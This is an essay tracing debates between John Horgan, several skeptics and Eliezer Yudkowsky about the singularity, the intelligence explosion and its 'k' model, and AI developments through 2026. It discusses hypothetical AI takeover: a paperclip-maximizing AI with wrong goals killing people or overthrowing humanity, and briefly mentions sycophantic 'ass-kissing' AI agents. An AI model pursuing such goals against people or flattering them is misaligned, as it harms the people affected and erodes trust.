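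Elsewhere, Horgan was usually the guest. He discussed mysticism and "transhumanist technohype" in *Rational Mysticism and TechnoHype* (2006), an interview published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. He later appeared on the video series Singularity 1on1. In that interview, *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, the host, Danaylov, told viewers to hear the guests' answers and then make up their own minds. Believers in the singularity were evidently willing to listen to him. On Bloggingheads, though, Yudkowsky was the one who kept returning to the subject, with a series of skeptics.

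### Lanier, Aaronson and Pigliucci

Among those skeptics, Jaron Lanier argued with him mainly about belief and consciousness, Scott Aaronson disagreed about timing, and Massimo Pigliucci doubted that a singularity was feasible at all.

Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, talked with Yudkowsky for almost 85 minutes around the start of November 2008. A blog post about the conversation, *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), lists topics including whether people are machines, the point of trying to explain consciousness, whether there is "anything but quarks", and Clippy, Microsoft Office's often unwanted cartoon paper clip assistant. The blogger added that they discussed when AI might arrive and what it would mean for humanity. But one viewer wished that somebody had defended a time frame, arguing that people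 should act differently if AI is ten years away than if it is several thousand.

The blogger then reprinted an old column about Kurzweil's predictions for 2030 and 2045, as if it covered the same subject. Like Horgan that year, the blogger conflated Yudkowsky with Kurzweil.

When Lanier compared belief in AI to religion, Yudkowsky asked which of his beliefs was false. One viewer thought they had misunderstood each other. On this reading, Lanier meant that scientific reasoning cannot settle a question with so many unknowns, so people who claim to have answered it are relying on something else. He was not claiming that any particular belief was false. That is a better objection than Horgan's, because it is about the quality of the evidence and not the believers' hopes. But if there are too many unknowns to say that superhuman machines are coming, nobody can rule them out either, and people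 still have to decide whether to prepare.

Another viewer took Lanier's practical argument to be that people who believe in strong AI tend to write bad software. Clippy is decent evidence that programmers shouldn't pretend their products understand the user, but it has no bearing on whether a later program might really do so.

Many of the viewers who commented found Lanier evasive, including a newcomer from Bloggingheads who had expected to side with him. One dissenter told Yudkowsky flatly that he had lost, and worried that everyone else was taking Yudkowsky's side.

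Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computers, recorded his diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that it was mostly about the singularity and the many-worlds interpretation, and he apologized in case the two of them had agreed too much. They disagreed about dates, and readers who had watched it were soon arguing over Aaronson's estimate that machines would need more than a thousand years to match human intelligence. One reader asked what people could do that computers would not be able to do within twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment," but language models were writing passable comments well before the twenty years were up.

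Aaronson still took the subject seriously. He wrote that if someone believed the singularity was near and that people could affect its outcome in predictable ways, it would be sensible to be "really, really obsessed" with it, as Yudkowsky was. This is a good answer to Horgan's accusation of escapism. Aaronson's two conditions also separate timing from danger. He himself estimated that the singularity was not near, but a person could believe it was near and still doubt that people could predictably affect its outcome, because nobody in 2009 knew enough to steer machines that did not yet exist.

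Yudkowsky's manner put off some of Aaronson's readers, one of whom called it pushy and condescending. Aaronson admitted that it had sometimes bothered him too, but he refused to dismiss what people say because they sound like know-it-all children, an "argument" that had often been used against him. But manner probably counts for a lot in a contest over credibility, which is the kind Horgan had supposedly won.

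A reader in the same thread raised a more technical objection to the intelligence explosion than any in Horgan's essay. The reader argued that no mind, however clever, could deduce everything about the universe while shut in a room, because it would have to run experiments, and these take time. The objection is strong for physics and for biology, where a cell culture grows at its own pace. It is weaker for a program that improves its own code, because the program can test a change by running it, though a large test might still need a great deal of computing time.

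Other readers tried to name early signs that the singularity was approaching. One proposed a car that, within ten years, could drive itself from a suburb through downtown rush-hour traffic and then park. Such a car would be evidence about what machines can do. Another reader proposed a device that tracks the electrical activity of an entire human brain at a scale finer than a millimeter and a millisecond. This would mostly help people who want to copy a brain.

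Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who had trained as a biologist, debated Yudkowsky in "The Great Singularity Debate" on Science Saturday in 2010. According to MIRI's *New Transcript* post about the episode, they tried to examine the assumptions behind the claim that a singularity is plausible. A viewer complained that Pigliucci kept switching between doubting that a computer could have a human intelligence and doubting that it could have any intelligence at all. Only the second doubt counts against Good's argument.

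## From the 2016 written interview to 2026

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky again in 2016, this time in writing, for his Scientific American blog. He was no less skeptical, and in his introduction he cited Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of smart people who believe things Horgan finds "preposterous." But now he asked how Yudkowsky's views differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky answered with eleven points.

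Yudkowsky rejected Moore's Law as a way to time AI progress, doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging humans with machines, and disputed Kurzweil's account of recent history. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in rich countries. He thought people could bring about a good outcome, but only through hard work that the most important actors might have little immediate reason to do. He had also stopped using the word "singularity", which he called a "suitcase word" with incompatible meanings.

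The only threshold Yudkowsky cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He wrote that nobody had a graph of progress toward it, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. His forecast has no date, so Horgan's long list of missed dates doesn't count against it, but Yudkowsky also can't get much credit for the timing if it comes true.

Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want to be a cyborg, and asked why Horgan had added that detail. Extra detail often makes a story more convincing, but two things can never be more probable together than either is alone. This rule counts against Kurzweil's combined prediction of AI, merger with machines and endless life. It also applies to Yudkowsky's forecast of disaster, which requires several things to go wrong.

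### Escapism as evidence

Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", which "never works." He argued that if engineers build an AI that can improve itself, it will either improve rapidly or stall, and which happens depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so finding escapists among the believers is little evidence either way. Similarly, he said, the reason to disbelieve in goblins in a closet should be that someone looked inside, not that the belief is childish.

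He was right about the machines, but "never" is too strong. Most people cannot judge the algorithms for themselves and have to decide how far to trust someone who claims to. If a futurist longs for the singularity so much that he would predict it whether or not it was coming, his prediction is worthless as testimony, and readers should ignore it. But ignoring it only returns them to the view they held before they heard it, so Horgan's suspicion, even if correct, is not evidence that the singularity won't come.

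A forecaster's record is usually a better guide than his motives. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), which covers Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, recalls Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a good reason to distrust his confidence, though the reviewer allowed that a "serial doom-monger" can turn out to be right.

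### When improvements build on each other

Yudkowsky reduced Good's intelligence explosion to one number, *k*. An AI makes an improvement of size *d* to itself. Now that it is smarter, it finds another of size *k* × *d*, then one of size *k*² × *d*, and so on. After *n* rounds, if *k* stays constant and isn't exactly 1, the total is:

*d* × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*)

With a first improvement of size 1, small differences in *k* soon matter a great deal:

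| *k* | Size of the 20th improvement | Total after 20 rounds | Total after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 4.9 | just under 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 187 | 7,344 |

At 0.8 the total can never pass 5. Yudkowsky called this outcome a fizzle. At 1.2 the improvements keep growing, and if this continues for long enough, the result is superintelligence.

The worked example assumes that someone can measure intelligence on a single scale and add up the gains, that each gain depends only on the one before, and that *k* never changes. The last assumption matters most. If *k* starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.02 each round, the total after 20 rounds is only about 42, and by then the improvements are shrinking. Yudkowsky did not assume a constant *k*, but his argument depended on *k* staying above 1 for a long stretch.

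The model also leaves out time. If *k* is 1.2 but each round takes 20 percent longer than the last, the AI gains the same amount every month, so there is no explosion. A round might take longer because the AI needs new chips or has to wait for the results of an experiment, as a reader of Aaronson's blog had objected in 2009.

Yudkowsky argued that *k* was likely to be high enough. Chess programs had not run into diminishing returns at the human level. Mutations that help only very slightly do not spread through a whole population, so the ones that improved our ancestors' brains must have kept giving more than a slight advantage. Signals in a human nerve fiber travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to perfect than its hardware.

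This is good evidence that human intelligence is not a ceiling. It is much weaker evidence about *k*, because programmers improved the chess programs and natural selection improved brains. Playing better chess did not make a program better at programming, and natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved. In 2016 nobody had seen an AI do AI research well enough to measure whether one improvement led to a larger one.

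### Mosquito nets and paperclips

Yudkowsky answered Horgan's complaint about neglected problems more directly. He granted that there might be no intelligence explosion, or that the methods engineers use to control weaker AIs might keep working on stronger ones. In that case, MIRI's work would have been unnecessary, and its donors could have bought mosquito nets instead. But he said people might also fight malaria and limit carbon emissions, only for an AI with the wrong goals to kill the children they had saved. He thought the second outcome was more likely, and wanted MIRI to do the research that people would "desperately wish had begun 30 years earlier."

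A third possibility is that the danger is real but nothing MIRI did in 2016 could reduce it, in which case the donors would also be wasting their money. So Yudkowsky had to show both that the danger was probable and that early research would help. Aaronson had made the same point in 2009.

Horgan, who had spent years arguing that people can end war, liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would see that violence is stupid. He asked if he was naive, and Yudkowsky said he thought so. A goal itself cannot be stupid, only the choices made in pursuit of it, so a machine that wants only to make paperclips is not wrong to prefer a world with more of them. People often cooperate because they would lose too much by fighting, but a machine strong enough to take them apart for their atoms would not have that reason to cooperate.

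This refutes the idea that intelligence alone makes a mind peaceful, but it does not show that engineers will build anything like the paperclip machine. Yudkowsky pictured a vast space of possible minds in which all of humanity is a tiny dot, but engineers do not pick from that space at random. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may well start closer to human minds than he feared, though that is no guarantee.

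### Horgan and ChatGPT

Horgan continued to portray AI as a field that had not kept its promises. In a December 2020 column, "Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?", he recalled the special issue he had worked on at *IEEE Spectrum*. Mind Matters quoted this recollection in April 2021, in an article about his endorsement of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik J. Larson, who had founded two AI companies.

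Larson had predicted in his book that programs would not soon overcome several obstacles to machine conversation, but ChatGPT overcame them. He admitted this in October 2023 at Stevens Institute of Technology, where Horgan teaches, and called the program an "engineering marvel." But he still thought it was probably a dead end as a route to superintelligence, according to Horgan's *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023).

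Larson's example was a wet street. Rain is the likely cause, but a water tanker could have spilled its load, or a car could have hit a fire hydrant. Choosing the best explanation takes common sense, meaning a broad model of how the world works. ChatGPT only predicts which words are likely to follow others, based on patterns in a huge collection of text, and Larson didn't believe this could supply such a model. He pointed out that it invented causal links between unrelated events, and that nobody could predict which questions would make it fail. Unlike Horgan's objection in 2008, Larson's didn't depend on whether anyone could decode the brain.

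Part of the talk was out of date before Horgan posted it. Larson said that ChatGPT was almost worthless on current events because its data ended in January 2022. In a postscript, Horgan added that Microsoft had since connected it to a search engine.

Horgan was becoming worried. He told Stevens News that ChatGPT was fun but that he was "more worried right now about the downside." Larson worried about misinformation and autonomous weapons, and complained that stories about sentient, hostile machines distract people from both. This repeats the old charge of escapism, except that AI is now one of the real problems. Horgan's website lists later columns titled "How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters" (June 2023) and "I Hate AI!" (March 2026). In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, posted in September, Horgan (2026) wrote, "Artificial intelligence freaks me out," before describing an email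 from an "AI agent" called Wren.

His alarm has not made him a believer. In February 2026 Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, imagined a godlike computer at the end of time, which he says he became during a drug trip in 1981. It tries to work out why anything exists, fails, and goes "bonkers." He admitted that he could be wrong, since he had been tripping. He considered what a superintelligence could know and left aside whether anyone will build one. But he recommended his "The Singularity Cult", from four months earlier, as further reading, so he evidently still stood by the charge in its title.

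Horgan also reposted a 1993 exchange with Marvin Minsky that has become much more relevant. Minsky had told him that people would soon build machines that surpass them as scientists. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that Minsky called him a racist when he objected that this would be machine science, not human science. The distinction lets Horgan keep a version of *The End of Science* even if machines make great discoveries, because human beings might still have reached their own limit, but it gives no reason to doubt that machines will make those discoveries.

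### A skeptic who changed his mind

Aaronson had once been close to Horgan's position. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a post he wrote after reading Kurzweil, he accepted that people might have superintelligent AI in a century. But he thought this was less likely than believers did, and that it was no excuse to neglect war, poverty, disease and climate change.

In December 2023, people who fear AI were mocking Aaronson online for his 2009 diavlog. He had told Yudkowsky that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", so for all he knew human-level AI might take thousands of years. In his blog post *On being wrong about AI*, he agreed with his critics on one point, that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI would transform civilization within a decade or so. When he saw evidence of this during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI to work on AI safety.

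His defense of his younger self is awkward for Yudkowsky too. He recalled that Yudkowsky had seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Instead, researchers made neural networks much larger, and the networks kept improving in ways neither man had foreseen. Kurzweil was one of the few who had predicted something like this, though Aaronson still found his dates absurdly precise. In the comments, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said that many of Kurzweil's predictions had proved more accurate than his own and that he was leaning more toward Kurzweil over time. Horgan had attacked Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had disowned him, but Kurzweil's faith in computing power proved more justified than either would have expected.

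Aaronson concluded that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He had considered himself radically uncertain, but in practice he had assumed that little would change. Horgan made a similar mistake in 2008. He showed that nobody knew how to build a mind and treated this as a reason to think that nobody would do it soon.

Aaronson changed his mind about timing, but he did not start predicting doom. He had given a 2 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and joked that he got it by taking the geometric mean of 50 percent and 0.1 percent, the numbers his two sets of friends might consider sane. He later explained that the estimate covered only scenarios like the paperclip machine, and that he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

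### The claims in late 2026

Horgan's doubts about general machine ability have held up poorly. ARC-AGI-1 tests reasoning with colored-grid puzzles meant to be easy for people and new to the machine. GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, scored about 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power.

AI has improved just as quickly at mathematics. Mark Srednicki, the first commenter on Aaronson's post, saw no sign in 2023 that human-level AI was close. He said he would be impressed if an AI found the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, and noted that ChatGPT still couldn't multiply. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The contest is for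 school students, but every problem requires an original proof.

None of these results required deciphering the neural code. Larson's "dead end" claim also looks doubtful, since the results came from language models of the same general kind as ChatGPT, further trained to work through problems step by step.

AI has also begun to do more of the work of improving AI, as Good's argument requires. In response to recent progress in automating AI research, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). But the share of the research that AI does is not a measure of *k*, because that share could double even if each improvement to the models was harder to find than the last.

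Others expect a much longer wait. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, meaning that the date never gets closer. The joke worked much better when AI was making little visible progress.

Horgan's case against uploading has held up far better. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published in *Nature* a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons there while the mouse watched videos. This is a huge advance on mapping a worm's 302 neurons, but a human brain has more than a million times the volume, and engineers could not learn from a map alone how every part behaves. Nobody has uploaded a person. If superintelligent machines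 eventually make uploading possible, it will be a result of the singularity rather than a way to reach it.

### The religion comparison since 2016

Horgan originally used neuroscience to lead up to the comparison with religion, and IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* still presented the two together. Later writers have mostly left out the neuroscience, and they have extended the comparison to people who fear AI. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* put Kurzweil among those awaiting immortality and Yudkowsky among those who "feared the day of judgment." In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, the critic Watkins (2025) saw an old obsession with death and a new fear of a "techno-deity" in Yudkowsky's warnings. In The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, the law professor Tim Wu said Silicon Valley viewed artificial general intelligence as "the Second Coming."

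People in the industry have given these writers plenty of material. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, according to an *MIT Technology Review* feature quoted by Mind Matters. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, found "magical thinking" in popular ideas about AGI and connected it with conspiracy theories, in remarks from the same feature reprinted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025). This is better evidence about the culture of AI companies than Horgan had in 2008, but it is little help in judging what their machines can do.

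The SSRC essay goes much further, arguing that because the warnings resemble older prophecies of the apocalypse, they should matter less to policymakers than to people curious about buried, age-old fears. Yudkowsky objected to this inference in 2016, and Good's 1965 paper shows why it is a bad one. As jefftk points out, the paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This sounds like a promise of salvation, but anyone can check the argument about machines designing machines without considering what Good hoped for.

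Some recent critics argue about the machines themselves. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Yudkowsky's own rule about added details implies that his conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable step it depends on. In November 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by the psychologist Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom, a distinction that the comparison with religion tends to blur.

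Altman's remark in July that we are in the singularity was stranger, because believers had always put the singularity in the future. By the end of the month, Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) had used the remark to introduce a list of science fiction. The remark is hard to defend in any of the three senses that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. Kurzweil's merger with machines has not happened. Forecasters are still publishing dates, which would be pointless if we had passed Vinge's event horizon. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion soon, puts its start in 2027.

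Robert Wright still interviews people about AI on the site where Horgan questioned Yudkowsky, and in 2026 he published a book about AI, *The God Test*. In an excerpt titled *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls meeting Geoffrey Hinton that year and failing to grasp the power of his work on neural networks, which later won Hinton a Nobel Prize. Horgan started at *IEEE Spectrum* the same year, and the AI boom of the 1980s left him with a lasting distrust of the field's promises.
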